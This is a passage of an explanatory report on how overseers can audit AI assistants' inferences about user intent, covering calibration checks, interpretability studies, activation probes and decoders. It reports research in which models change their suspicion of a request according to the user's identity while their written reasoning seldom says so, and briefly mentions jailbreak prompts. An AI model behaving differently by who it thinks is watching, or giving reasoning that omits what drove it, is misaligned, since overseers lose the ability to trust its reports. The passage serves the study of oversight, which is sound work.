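Given the words and the deletion, the probability of shortening is 87% with the first change and 20% with the second. Records of other requests would help to decide between the two changes, because the first raises the share of all users who type the phrase from 24% to 35%. But Armstrong and Mindermann showed that no record of behaviour can rule out every rival explanation, so a program can match the records and still be wrong about what people want.

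The charts used for these comparisons can also mislead. In *Recommendations for visual predictive checks in Bayesian workflow*, Säilynoja, Johnson and colleagues (2025) warn that many common charts rest on their own assumptions. For instance, a chart of averages would show a perfect match if every simulated user deleted two paragraphs while half the real users deleted four and the rest none.

### Testing the inference on users whose goals are known

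Gelman and colleagues suggest that simulated data are the only place to check directly what a program infers about hidden quantities, such as a user's goal. The systematic version of this is simulation-based calibration:

1. Draw a goal from the program's prior.
2. Simulate the words and edits of a user with that goal.
3. Give the inference code the words and edits but not the goal.
4. Compare its estimate with the true goal, and repeat this many times.

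If an overseer uses the two-goal program to simulate 10,000 users, about 1,238 delete a paragraph and say "clean this up", and 881 of those want a shorter report. The program should therefore give a 71% probability that a user who does both wants a shorter report. If a bug made it count the deletion twice, it would give 95%, and the overseer would see the mismatch.

A program that ignored the evidence and always reported 50% would pass a cruder version of this test, because half the simulated users want each goal. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2022) shows how to catch such a program with a test quantity that depends on the evidence. For each simulated user, the overseer takes the true goal and a goal drawn at random from the program's estimate. She checks which makes the user's behaviour more probable, and tosses a coin if they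 tie. The true goal wins half the time if the program is correct, but 69% of the time if it ignores the evidence, even when the only evidence is the first edit. The full method ranks the true goal among many drawn goals. The paper shows that, with the right test quantities, the method can in principle detect any mismatch between the simulator and the inference.

This check can find coding mistakes and sampling errors like the one that made open-ended SIPS miss "chump", but it doesn't show where the fault is. It also can't detect a false assumption about people that is built into both the simulator and the inference code. If both use β = 1, the program passes, even if real users have a β of 0.25 and the 71% should be 35%. In *Simulation based calibration checking workflow*, Modrák (2022) therefore treats the check as a subroutine in a larger process. The subroutine starts from a precise description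 of a model and tests whether the code implements it.

The repetition also takes time. On puzzles like Block Words, inference for 1,000 simulated players with ten actions each would take about 43 minutes using open-ended SIPS with ten samples, and about 20 hours using exact inference. A developer can do this before release, but an overseer investigating one complaint may care only about sessions like the one in dispute. Sailynoja et al. (2026) propose a variant for such cases that tests the inference given the observed data.

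### Changing one thing at a time

An overseer can also vary the program's inputs without changing its code. The table shows this for the two-goal program, with the same penalties for a wrong edit as before.

| Change | Probability of shortening | Edit with the lower expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | Fix the formatting |
| Prior for shortening 40%, not 50% | 62% | Fix the formatting |
| Prior for shortening 60%, not 50% | 79% | Cut text |
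| β = 0.8, not 1 | 62% | Fix the formatting |
| β = 1.2, not 1 | 79% | Cut text |
| Leave out the words | 88% | Cut text |
| Leave out the deletion | 25% | Fix the formatting |

Changing the prior from 50% to 60% would reverse the decision to fix the formatting, and nobody could defend choosing exactly 50% over 60%. The reversal would matter little, because at 79% the two edits have expected losses of about 2.5 and 2.6. An overseer should worry more when a small change to an input reverses a decision and the expected losses are far apart.

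The last two rows show which evidence mattered. Without the words "clean this up", the assistant would have cut text, so if the user complains that it ignored her deletion, the overseer can point to those words as the reason. Removing one piece of evidence at a time works badly when several pieces support the same conclusion. After four deletions and the same words, shortening has a probability of 99.9%. Leaving out any one deletion lowers that only to 99.3%, so each deletion looks unimportant. The overseer has to remove them as a group to see their effect.

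An overseer can vary the inputs automatically. *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling* (2021) recommends raising the prior or the likelihood to a power close to 1, which strengthens or weakens it slightly, and checking how the posterior changes. The paper warns that a model can show no sensitivity and still not be well behaved, as in the report program. Raising its two equal priors to the same power leaves them equal, so the method finds no sensitivity to the prior, even though moving one of them from 50% to 60% changes what the assistant does.

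### Evidence that fits none of the goals

A list of goals with percentages leaves out the overall probability of the evidence, which is the denominator in Bayes' rule. An overseer should ask for this number, because an odd action by the user, such as blacking out a name, can lower it without changing the percentages.

Any particular series of 20 edits is improbable, so a low probability isn't alarming by itself. The overseer needs to know how often simulated users do something at least as improbable. If they do so only once in 1,000 runs, the program probably has the wrong goals or the wrong model of how people pursue them. An alarm set at one in 100 would go off about twice a day for a worker who makes 200 requests a day, even if the program were perfect. The alarm would also miss the user who deletes confidential paragraphs, as a "none of these" hypothesis would.

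In the 2019 discussion paper *Usability of Probabilistic Programming Languages*, Blackwell, Kohn and colleagues asked whether a program could detect such a mismatch while running, as new data came in. They listed this among the questions programmers urgently needed answered, and thought existing checks had only begun to address it.

### How well do people read these programs?

Most of these checks need someone who can read the program or interpret its output. Blackwell and colleagues found that researchers had paid very little attention to whether people can. Even simple probabilities can be hard to judge. They give an example in which someone tosses two coins and tells you that one came up tails. Many people put the chance that the other is heads at 50%, but it is 67%, because three equally likely results remain and two of them include a head. An overseer who makes this mistake will also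 struggle to judge whether a deletion should raise the probability of shortening from 8% to 52%.

Experts have a different problem. The code describes a model and leaves the calculation to an algorithm, so when the result is wrong, they often have to work out what the algorithm did with the model. *Online and Interactive Bayesian Inference Debugging*, by Nussbaumer, Böck and Cito (2025), measured how hard this is. They gave 18 students, researchers and practitioners with experience of probabilistic programming three programs each, all with planted faults. For the first program, participants could use any tools. For the other two, they could also use the researchers' debugger, which plots results during inference, warns of likely faults and suggests repairs.

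On the two harder programs, people fixed an average of 6% of the faults without the debugger, and 69% and 75% with it. After five minutes, 83% of those with the debugger had found a fault, compared with 6% of those without. The comparison somewhat favors the debugger because everyone worked without it first, when they had less practice, and only six people attempted each program without it. In a statistical model that allowed for learning, the debugger still increased the chance of fixing a fault in the harder programs by nearly 50 percentage points.

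The low scores without help are a reason to doubt that an auditor will find mistakes just by reading. One of the faults, which the researchers had introduced by accident while preparing the task, left some variables unused. In a program about a user, a fault like that could mean that her words never affect the estimate. But most of the faults concerned the settings of the sampling algorithm, and none was a false assumption about the world. The study therefore gives little evidence about whether people would notice that 12% is too high a chance of a stray deletion.

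Non-programmers may do better with diagrams alongside the code. Blackwell and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment by Maria Gorinova and others, in which novices saw a program's code next to live diagrams of its variables and their probabilities. The novices worked faster and more confidently than with code alone, and more often described what the model meant instead of what each line did.

However, people can become more confident without understanding more. *Does Interacting Help Users Better Understand the Structure of Probabilistic Models?* (Taka, Stein and Williamson, 2022) asked 26 people, recruited regardless of their knowledge of statistics, 19 questions about how the variables in three models were related. Half of them saw fixed plots. The others could select a range of values for one variable and watch the rest change, as an overseer might move a slider for β and watch the estimate.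 Interacting with the plots helped most with unfamiliar kinds of model and made people more confident overall. On one question, it made them noticeably more confident but no more accurate.

Software can do some of the reviewing. In *RefineStat*, Kanda, Ugare and Misailovic (2025) had small language models write probabilistic programs and found that some ran but described the wrong statistical model. For example, a program might supply a variance where the language expects a standard deviation, so a spread of 3 becomes 9. Their system checks each statement against the rules of the language as the language model writes it. It then runs seven diagnostic tests and, if too many fail, has the language model rewrite the priors or the likelihood. On five datasets, the resulting programs often matched or beat those from larger models such as OpenAI's o3.

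These models had at most 8 billion parameters, so current ones probably make fewer of these mistakes. But the diagnostics only measure whether the sampling worked and how well the program predicts data it hasn't seen. Both repairs to the three-goal program predict the 250 deletions, so such tests would give an overseer no reason to prefer the one that gives shortening 87% over the one that gives it 20%.

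### Does seeing inside a model help people catch its mistakes?

The best evidence comes from a much simpler kind of model. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four preregistered experiments with 3,800 members of the public. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with help from a formula that used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some saw the whole formula, including the \$350,000 it added for every bathroom, and others saw only its prediction. The predictions were the same for everyone.

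People who saw the two-fact formula were much better at guessing what it would predict, so they understood it. They didn't follow it more closely on ordinary apartments, although they would have done better if they had. To test whether people could detect errors, the study used an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the formula priced far too high. People corrected that price less when they could see the formula, and the table shows by how much. The gaps are in standard deviations, calculated from the reported test statistics.

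| Experiment | People compared | How much less they corrected the price |
|---|---|---|
| 1: New York prices | 998 | 0.19 |
| 2: Prices scaled down to typical US levels | 598 | 0.34 |
| 3: People gave their own estimate first | 802 | No significant difference |
| 4: No warning | 397 | 0.37 |
| 4: Warning that the apartment was unusual | 403 | No significant difference |

These effects are small to moderate, but they count against the hope that readable code will protect users. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the details of the formula distracted people from the strange apartment. The fourth experiment fits this explanation, since a one-line warning removed the gap.

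Transparency can still be useful. The researchers designed the strange apartment by reading the formula and noticing that it would overvalue bathrooms, which they say would have been harder with a hidden model. Reading the formula helped people who had time to look for its weak points, but it hindered people who were judging one case after another. The experiments involved only one formula and one kind of task, and nobody has run the equivalent with programs that infer intent.

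The results suggest that an assistant should show the estimate and any warning about unusual evidence first, and the code only on request. They also suggest that an auditor reviewing a session should write down what she thinks the user wanted before looking at the program's answer.

### The user, the developer and the outside auditor

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues point out that a regulator, a data scientist and a manager may each need something different from a model. The people who might oversee an assistant may also have different needs.

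A user is usually the only person who knows what she wants, while the participants pricing apartments didn't know the true price. If the assistant shows her "You probably want this shorter, because you deleted a paragraph", she can tell whether that's wrong without reading the code. A short list of possible goals in plain words, with the main evidence for each and a "none of these" option, would let her correct the estimate in seconds. But she can't tell from her own sessions whether the program is well calibrated, and she has little reason to check it when the edit looks fine. She also won't correct the estimate behind a change she doesn't notice.

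A developer's safety team can run every check, including simulation-based calibration before each release and comparisons with thousands of real sessions. But it doesn't know users' true goals, so it has to hire people and assign them goals, or ask a sample of users afterwards what they meant. Users who answer may differ from those who don't, and some will report the goal that the assistant's edit suggested to them.

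An outside auditor is more independent but relies on the developer for material. To recompute an estimate, she needs the exact version of the program, any language model it calls, the sampling settings, the penalty assigned to each mistake and a log of what the user and the assistant did. If that language model is no longer available, as with CLIPS, she can't repeat the calculation. She can still bring her own test users, give them goals she suspects the program leaves out, and see what the assistant reports. She doesn't need the code for this, but reading it would help her choose which goals to test, as the formula helped the people who came up with the three-bathroom apartment example.

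### A readable record of what someone wants

Intent estimates that are easy for an auditor to read are also easy for anyone else who obtains the records. An ordinary log of a user's words and edits already reveals a good deal, but someone has to read it and draw conclusions. An intent estimate states those conclusions explicitly, with probabilities. An employer could search a year of office records for everyone the assistant had ever given a 20% chance of preparing to leave the company. If the program were perfectly calibrated and the search returned 50 people, about 40 of them would have had no such plan, but a manager might treat all 50 as disloyal.

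If a developer left sensitive goals off the list, the assistant would misread the people who have them, such as the user removing confidential material. Including her goal helps the assistant understand her, but it also creates a record that she had something to hide.

Some checks need much less of this information than others. Reading the program, varying β and testing the inference on simulated users require no data about real people. To measure calibration on real users, a developer could keep only the probability the program gave its leading goal and whether the user confirmed that goal, without storing the goal itself. Comparing simulated behaviour with real behaviour requires records of what people did, but not their names. Explaining a disputed edit requires the most information, because the overseer needs the user's words, her edits and the estimate together.

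That full record could stay on the user's device, and she could release it if she wanted to complain. But an auditor would then see only the sessions in which somebody had noticed a problem. A random sample would also include unnoticed mistakes, but it would expose the probable intentions of people who never asked for an audit.

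## Can intent be read out of an end-to-end learned assistant instead?

Part of the case for explicit programs is that a learned assistant gives an overseer nowhere to look. Its network has no list of goals and no line that sets a prior. But while the network processes a conversation it produces long lists of numbers called activations, and anyone who can run it on their own machines can record them. Researchers can now read a good deal about the user from these numbers, which weakens that part of the case. (A developer could also train a network to imitate an explicit program's answers, but the methods here take the assistant as it is.)

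### What a probe measures

The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that predicts one chosen fact from the activations. Suppose an overseer wants to know whether the office assistant has interpreted "clean this up" as a request for a shorter report. She could build a probe in four steps.

1. Collect a few thousand requests where she knows what the user wanted.
2. Run the assistant on each one and record the activations at one layer, or stage of processing, just before it starts to reply.
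3. Find a weight for each number in the activations, so that the weighted sum is high when the user wanted a shorter text and low when she didn't.
4. Test the weights on requests that played no part in step 3.

With $h$ for the activations, $w$ for the weights and $b$ for a constant, the probe's output is:

$$P(\text{shorten} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(w \cdot h + b))}$$

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If $h$ is (1.2, −0.5), $w$ is (2, 1) and $b$ is −0.4, the weighted sum is 2.4 − 0.5 − 0.4 = 1.5, and the probe gives shortening a probability of 82%.

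A probe that does well in step 4 shows that the activations contain information about the user's goal, but that information may only reflect the user's wording. If most people who wanted a shorter text used the word "long", the probe could score well by detecting that word.

Alex Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, designed an experiment to rule this out. In each message, someone shares a thing they have made, such as a birdhouse, and wants either recognition or criticism. The messages differ only in their opening words, which show what the sender wants. Kwon wrote eight wordings for each wish, trained the probe on seven pairs and tested it on the eighth. A classifier that only counted words scored 48% on the new wordings, no better than chance. A probe on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, scored 74% at layer 6 and 100% at layer 24, so the network seems to compute the sender's wish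 over successive layers. Probes on five other open models also reached 100%.

In a harder version, the senders only implied what they wanted, by mentioning that the object was a birthday present for their mother or that it was going in a portfolio. Probes identified the implied wish 87% to 95% of the time, compared with 65% for word counts. Birthday presents are a warmer subject than portfolios, so the probes may have been detecting warmth instead. To check, Kwon trained probes on warm messages and tested them on neutral ones, where they scored between 63% and 83%. Some of the signal therefore reflected what the sender wanted, though at 63% little of it transferred to neutral messages.

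This comes closer than anything else in these studies to an intent estimate in the sense used so far, because recognition and criticism are things a person might want from an assistant. But it is still a choice between two wishes that Kwon picked in advance.

### A dashboard beside the chat window

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from an open-source chatbot's activations. They used synthetic conversations for users with known attributes as training data. A dashboard showed the readings to ordinary users next to the chat, and users could change an attribute if they thought the chatbot had it wrong.

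Nineteen people tried it. After six turns of conversation, the readings were right 78% of the time. They were less accurate for women (58.6%) than for men (70.4%). Both figures are below 78%, presumably because they include earlier turns. Participants felt more in control of the chatbot, and seeing the readings helped them notice biased replies.

All four attributes describe who the user is. An overseer who learns that the assistant represents the user as a university-educated woman of 35 still doesn't know whether it is about to fix her headings or cut her introduction. Binz and colleagues found that facts like these barely helped models predict what an individual would do.

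People may also like a display of this kind without using it. In *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025), participants designed a chatbot for emotional support. One group saw a chart, computed from activations, of traits the chatbot was likely to have, such as empathy or a tendency to flatter. Participants needed the chart, because they misjudged 11 of the 15 traits that could be analysed. Those who saw it trusted the chatbot more, but they revised their designs in much the same way as those who didn't. The chart described the chatbot, not its user, but a dashboard of user attributes could also leave overseers worse off by making them trust an assistant more without helping them check it.

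### The user and the assistant's picture of her

Chen and colleagues trained their probes on users' actual attributes. But when an assistant is wrong about its user, an overseer needs to see the mistake. If the assistant mistakes a woman for a man, the readout should be "man", because that error will affect its replies.

In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation Transluce trained on what they call revealed beliefs. They give the model a follow-up request whose answer depends on a particular attribute of the user. If the user asks where to renew a driving licence and the model names an office in Tokyo, it is treating her as someone who lives in Japan. Another language model reads the replies and records the assumptions about the user in them.

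Choi and colleagues read the activations with LatentQA, a method from Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024). A second language model, the decoder, receives the activations in place of text and answers questions about them in ordinary language. To make the decoder, Choi and colleagues copy the model they want to study and train the copy as follows.

1. They list 80 attributes, such as marital status or how often the user exercises, and the values each can take.
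2. They write background instructions that give the model a value ("someone who fits in exercise a few times each month") and user messages for which it is relevant ("How many calories should I be eating per day?").
3. They keep only the cases where the model's reply shows that it used the information.
4. They give the decoder the activations from the user's message, but not those from the instruction that states the attribute, and train it to answer questions about what the model assumed.

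The decoder can also answer questions about attributes it never saw in training, so an overseer doesn't need a new probe for each one.

Choi and colleagues then tested the decoder on real conversations with Llama 3.1 8B. It identified the user's gender 61% of the time, while the model answered correctly 56% of the time when asked directly. The decoder matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time, more often than a probe trained on users' true gender did. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the decoder was right 47% of the time, and the model answered direct questions correctly 26% of the time in free text and 6% in multiple choice. Choi and colleagues suggest that asking may become less reliable as models become more capable. Another likely reason for the larger model's low scores when asked directly is that developers train larger models more thoroughly not to state guesses about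 people's gender.

These are small advantages on a hard test. Guessing between male and female would be right about half the time, and on several easier tests, asking the 8B model worked about as well as decoding. It is more useful to distinguish the assistant's errors about the user from the decoder's errors in reading the assistant. Suppose an attribute has two values, the assistant is right about 70% of its users, and the decoder reads the assistant correctly 80% of the time. If the errors are independent, the decoder is right about the user 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of the time. A perfect decoder would also score 62% if the assistant were right about only 62% of its users. An overseer who compares the readout only with the truth therefore can't tell whether to fix the assistant or the decoder.

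The same method could in principle reveal what an assistant thinks "clean this up" means. An overseer could copy the session and add the question "How many pages will the finished version have?" If the answer is about half the current number, the assistant thinks the user wants a shorter report.

A follow-up question can create the belief it is supposed to reveal. When Choi and colleagues asked Llama to write a story about the user, the main character was nearly always a woman, whatever the conversation had been about. They found only two requests that worked on real conversations, one for an imaginary Wikipedia summary box and one for an obituary, and these worked only for gender and only with the smaller model. Asking about the number of pages might similarly suggest to the assistant that length matters.

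### Learning from real conversations

In September 2026, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, described a way to avoid artificial cues about the user. It works like this:

1. A model reads a conversation and answers multiple-choice questions about the user. The probabilities it gives to the options serve as its belief.
2. A small added component compresses the model's activations from that conversation into 128 numbers.
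3. A second copy of the model, which sees a question but not the conversation, receives the 128 numbers as an addition to its own activations.
4. Training adjusts the added components until the second copy gives the same probabilities as the first.

The second copy receives no other information about the conversation, so the 128 numbers must contain whatever it needs to answer. Probes on these numbers did almost as well as probes on the full activations, which are 32 times longer. Holmov and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using about 58,000 conversations, a little over half of which were prompts written to get around a model's safety training.

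Holmov and colleagues chose 13 attributes, including user intent, which can only be "benign" or "adversarial". On 390 questions that AI companies typically forbid, the intent reading predicted whether Llama 3.1 8B would refuse with an AUC of 0.94. This means that, for a randomly chosen pair of one refused and one answered question, the reading has a 94% chance of being more adversarial for the refused one. They also found that the intent a model attributes to its user influences whether it refuses.

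A safety team could use this prediction, but it is less specific to intent than it sounds. Each question was the model's only evidence about the person asking, so a measure of how harmful the question was would also have predicted refusals. The label is also hard to interpret, because four of the inferred user attributes (adversarial, hostile, sceptical of AI and intolerant of errors) lie in nearly the same direction in the 128 numbers and so produce similar readings. Suppose the user with the report writes "I don't trust AI with figures, so leave the tables alone", and the reading moves towards "adversarial". The assistant may have inferred bad intent, or only that she is careful.

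The most useful result for anyone building a readout is the comparison between probes trained on different data. Holmov and colleagues trained one set of probes on stated cues, placing a sentence such as "I don't have much money" before an unrelated task. They trained another set on ordinary conversations, using the model's own multiple-choice answers as labels. The table shows how each set did on both kinds of data. Scores run from 0 to 1, rare values of an attribute count as much as common ones, and chance is 0.34.

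| Model | Trained on cues, tested on cues | Trained on cues, tested on conversations | Trained on conversations, tested on cues | Trained on conversations, tested on conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

The probes trained on cues fall from a near-perfect score of 0.99 to 0.43 on real conversations. The test is somewhat unfair to them, since the right answers for conversations are the model's multiple-choice answers, which the other probes were trained to predict, but the fall is too large for that alone to explain. It is a reason for caution about the dashboard, whose probes were trained on synthetic conversations, and about any near-perfect score on messages that follow a template. Kwon's probes did carry over to a set of hand-written messages, so training on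 templates doesn't always fail.

### Readings that nobody asked for

An overseer with a fixed list of attributes finds only what she thought to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method from Anthropic that needs no list. It trains two language models together. One turns an activation into a few short paragraphs of text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. The reward is higher when the rebuilt activation is closer to the original, so the text has to contain information about what the activation represents.

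The method revealed a mistaken picture of a user in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In one case, the explanations repeatedly described the user's first language as "really" Russian, even before the message mentioned vodka, the only obvious cue. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the vodka to champagne. This led them to suspect the training data, where they found prompts that someone had translated into English and paired with the original, untranslated replies.

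An explicit program can't contain a goal or trait that its author didn't think of. No one would have listed "secretly a Russian speaker" as a hypothesis about the user, but here a learned model had formed that hypothesis and a readout revealed it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also argue that such an unprompted finding is stronger evidence than the answer to a leading question, since a decoder asked whether the model thinks the user is Russian could guess.

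But the explanations are often wrong about details. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation named a particular chronicle that the text didn't mention. Claims were more reliable when they concerned the general theme or recurred at several points in the text. In the office, an explanation might correctly indicate that the assistant thinks the report is for a client and then invent a phone call with that client. An overseer can check the log for the phone call, but she has no similar way to check a claim about what the assistant thinks the user wants.

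The amount of text the method generates also limits its use. It writes about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) to explain the activation at a single token, so explaining every token of a 3,000-token session would take about 1.5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token in sessions longer than about 10,000 tokens.

Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, tried to make a decoder's answers easier to check. At each token, an encoder picks the 16 most active of 32,768 learned concepts. A decoder then answers questions about the model from those concepts alone. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it can't pick concepts to suit a particular answer. On questions about a user's gender or age, which its training didn't cover, the decoder did about as well as one given the full activations.

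In one test, Llama 3.1 8B refused 50 harmful requests, usually citing the user's safety. When asked whether the model was more worried about the user or itself, the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. An overseer can look up which concepts were active, and in 48 of the 50 cases, one of the strongest related to legal or formal contexts. That supports the decoder's answer, although the concept's full description also covers full stops and references to future events.

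Other concepts are even harder to interpret. When the model inferred that a user was male, the relevant concepts included the names "Jeff" and "Luis". These names might help a decoder guess the user's gender, but they explain almost nothing about why the assistant inferred it. The short list of concepts can also leave out information that matters. On one type of jailbreak, a prompt that tricks a model into complying, giving the decoder the full activations more than tripled how often it recognised the harmful request.

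### Does the assistant write down what it thinks the user wants?

Many current models write out some reasoning before they answer, and this is the easiest place to look for an intent estimate. The office assistant might write "She deleted two paragraphs, so she probably wants this shorter". Anyone can read the goal and the evidence in that sentence without a probe or access to the activations. Written reasoning is a good source when it includes whatever affected the reply.

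*User awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether models respond differently depending on who the user is. Coding tools such as Claude Code often show the model the user's email address. The researchers ran Claude Sonnet models on the same tasks under 280 identities, which ranged from members of the public to film stars and well-known AI researchers. The tasks had nothing to do with who the user was. They included rating an answer, estimating the model's own chance of solving a hard problem, and responding to a request that could be harmful.

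On average, the identity of a famous AI researcher made little difference. For example, it made Claude 1.5 percentage points less confident that it could solve a problem. But the effect was much larger for some people. Compared with a borderline request from a member of the public, Claude was 7.3 points less likely to treat the request as suspicious when it appeared to come from Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, and 14 points more likely when it appeared to come from the linguist Emily Bender. These individual figures are rough because each identity had only about 100 requests. Still, suspicion is a judgment about what the user intends, and it changed with the name even though the request was the same.

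Claude's reasoning hardly ever mentioned recognising the user. A language model read the reasoning from 14,066 trials and found such a remark in 0.84% of them. Anthropic releases only summaries of Sonnet's reasoning, so the summaries may have omitted some remarks.

Zhong and colleagues then compared 24 models from six families, using Askell's identity and several matched controls. Her name lowered the model's confidence that it would act as it had said it would in 22 of them, though the drop was statistically significant in only 16. Newer models mostly mentioned her less often in their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned her in 30% of its reasoning traces and GLM-4.6 in 64%, while Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 did so in less than 2%, although both still behaved differently when her name was present. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception among the newer models, at 63%.

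In another test, the instructions described the user as working on AI alignment but gave no famous name. Models then mentioned the user much more often, and switching off their reasoning weakened the effect far more than it did for famous names. One explanation is that models write down inferences they have to work out, but not associations that come with a name. If so, reasoning will be least informative about requests that seem easy. An assistant that automatically takes "clean this up" to mean "fix the formatting" may never write down that the request could mean something else.

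### How the readouts do on the five tests

The first test of an auditable estimate is whether an overseer can read its assumptions. With a learned assistant, the overseer can't see which goals it is able to consider. A probe's labels show only the goals that its builder listed. Suppose the assistant has correctly worked out that the user wants the reviewers' comments removed, but the probe's only labels are proofread, reformat and shorten. The probe might still report 60% for reformatting. An explicit program with the same gap would misunderstand the user, but here only the readout is wrong, so an overseer might "correct" an assistant that had made no mistake.

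She can measure something like a prior. When Holmov and colleagues averaged the 128 numbers over all their conversations, the typical user in all three models was a middle-income European man with benign intentions. This average is useful, but it depends on which conversations went into it, and nobody can edit it in the network as they could edit a line of code.

An overseer can partly trace an estimate to its evidence by rerunning the session without the user's deletion and seeing how far the reading for "shorten" drops. But she can't find a rule that connects the deletion to the reading, like the chances of a deletion that she could read and dispute in the three-goal program. To learn how deletions affect the network's estimates, she would have to vary many sessions and look for a pattern, which might not hold for the next document. Huang and colleagues' concepts explain how the decoder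 reached its answer, but they don't show which of the user's words or actions activated them.

Accuracy looks better, though good scores on artificial messages may not carry over to real ones. Calibration is harder to assess. A probe's 70% is its confidence in its label, which can differ from the assistant's confidence about the user. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make a similar point about using their explanations to detect whether a model suspects it is being tested. A score of 20% doesn't mean that the model gives this a 20% chance. Holmov and colleagues come closer to measuring the assistant's own confidence, because they train on the model's own probabilities. Even those vary with the wording of the question and the order of the options, so the researchers average over several versions.

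The fourth test is whether the assistant acts on what the overseer sees, and none of these readings is enough to show that it does. A probe can pick up information that the rest of the network never uses.

A user can always correct the assistant by telling it that it has misunderstood. Correcting the readout helps less. If an overseer adds "remove comments" to a probe's labels, she will see more, but the assistant will behave as before. Researchers can also edit the activations, but this still has side effects. When Holmov and colleagues tried to change one attribute in Llama, they succeeded 78% of the time, but the edits also changed the model's answers about other attributes 37% of the time.

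Most of these tests depend on access that few overseers have. Apart from Anthropic's work on its own models, the studies that read activations used open models with at most 70 billion parameters. An outside auditor of a commercial assistant would need the company's permission to record activations, or would have to rely on company readings that she can't reproduce. She would also have to recheck the probes whenever the company changed the model, because a probe fitted to one version may not work on the next.

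## Does the assistant act on the estimate that the overseer reads?

Suppose the office assistant shows its intent estimate in a panel beside the user's report, with 71% for shortening and 29% for reformatting. The user only wants the headings fixed, so she changes shortening to 5%. The panel accepts the change, but the assistant still cuts her introduction. Her correction made the estimate right but didn't affect the edit, because a program computed the estimate while a language model edited the report based on its own interpretation of the conversation.

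An assistant that ignores the estimate can go unnoticed for a long time, because the panel and the language model start from the same words and edits and will usually agree. Suppose there are two possible goals, and the panel and the model each identify the right one 90% of the time, with independent errors. They will agree in 82% of sessions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) even if neither influences the other. To find out whether the estimate affects what the assistant does, an overseer has to change the estimate, keep everything else in the session the same, and see whether the assistant's action changes as it should.

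What she finds will depend on how the developer connected the program to the assistant.

| Arrangement | What an overseer has to test | What correcting the estimate does |
|---|---|---|
| The program chooses the action | Whether the logged action follows from the estimate and the costs, and whether anything else makes its own guess on the way | Changes the action at a threshold she can calculate |
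| The program advises a language model | Whether the replies change when only the advice changes | Anything from a complete change to nothing |
| The program's answers train a network | Whether the network has similar beliefs and uses them | Nothing, unless someone retrains the network or edits its activations |

### When the program decides

CLIPS uses a fixed formula to choose the robot's moves from its estimate, so an overseer can check by arithmetic whether a move follows from the estimate. With the penalties in the report example, the assistant should start cutting only if the probability that the user wants the report shortened is above about 78%. Correcting the estimate from 71% to 60% should therefore not change what the assistant does, while correcting it to 85% should make it start cutting.

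In CLIPS's gridworld, an action is a single step or the use of a key, so the program's choice of action leaves nothing else to decide. If the program chose "cut text", a language model would still have to choose which paragraphs to remove, and it would use its own estimate of what the user wants. An overseer could test for this by giving the model the same order in sessions where the conversation suggests different reasons for cutting. The estimate can also stop affecting actions later, as happened in AssistanceZero, which no longer used its block predictions to choose actions once Laidlaw and colleagues had switched off the search.

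Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026) propose using a program of this kind to run systems built from several language models and tools, in *Position: Agentic AI Orchestration Should Be Bayes-Consistent*. The language models would supply predictions, and a separate controller would hold the probabilities and decide whether to call another tool, ask the user or stop. One reason for the separation is that a language model assigns probabilities to words. It may give "Sure" a probability close to 1 as the first word of its reply even when it is unclear which edit the user wants.

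Their examples are sketches, not finished systems, and they acknowledge that repeated reports may not be independent evidence. Suppose two language models both report that the user wants a shorter text, and the controller treats each report as four times as likely when it is true as when it is false. Starting from even odds, the controller reaches a 94% probability that she wants a shorter text. If the second model only repeats the first, the probability should be 80%. One of their remedies is to raise the likelihoods to a power below one, and a power of one half would bring this estimate back to 80%.

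Papamarkou and colleagues also propose showing users only simple controls, such as a confidence threshold, and hiding the updates. This would spare most users a lot of numbers, but a user can't correct an estimate she can't see, so she would need another way to access it.

### When the program only advises

Other designs keep a written belief about the user beside a language model and let the language model take it into account. In *Agents Thinking Fast and Slow* (2024), the assistant forms explicit beliefs about the user's goals, motivations and emotions, and these guide its planning and what it says. A newer system called PUMA, which Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe in *Know You Before You Speak*, does this for health counselling. It estimates which of three stages a client has reached: seeing no problem, admitting one without a plan, or getting ready to act. (This is readiness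 to change, and the designers chose the stage they want clients to reach, so it isn't quite an estimate of intent.)

On paper, PUMA picks its next move by a formula. For each possible action $a$, such as asking an open question or giving information, it calculates

$$G(a) = \mathbb{E}\big[H(\text{next stage} \mid \text{reply}, a)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_{\text{pref}}(\text{reply})\big]$$

and takes the action with the lowest total. The first term is the uncertainty about the client that would remain after her reply, and the second is lower when the reply is likely to be one the designers want. If a question scores 0.5 and 1.2 on the two terms, and advice scores 0.9 and 1.0, PUMA should ask the question.

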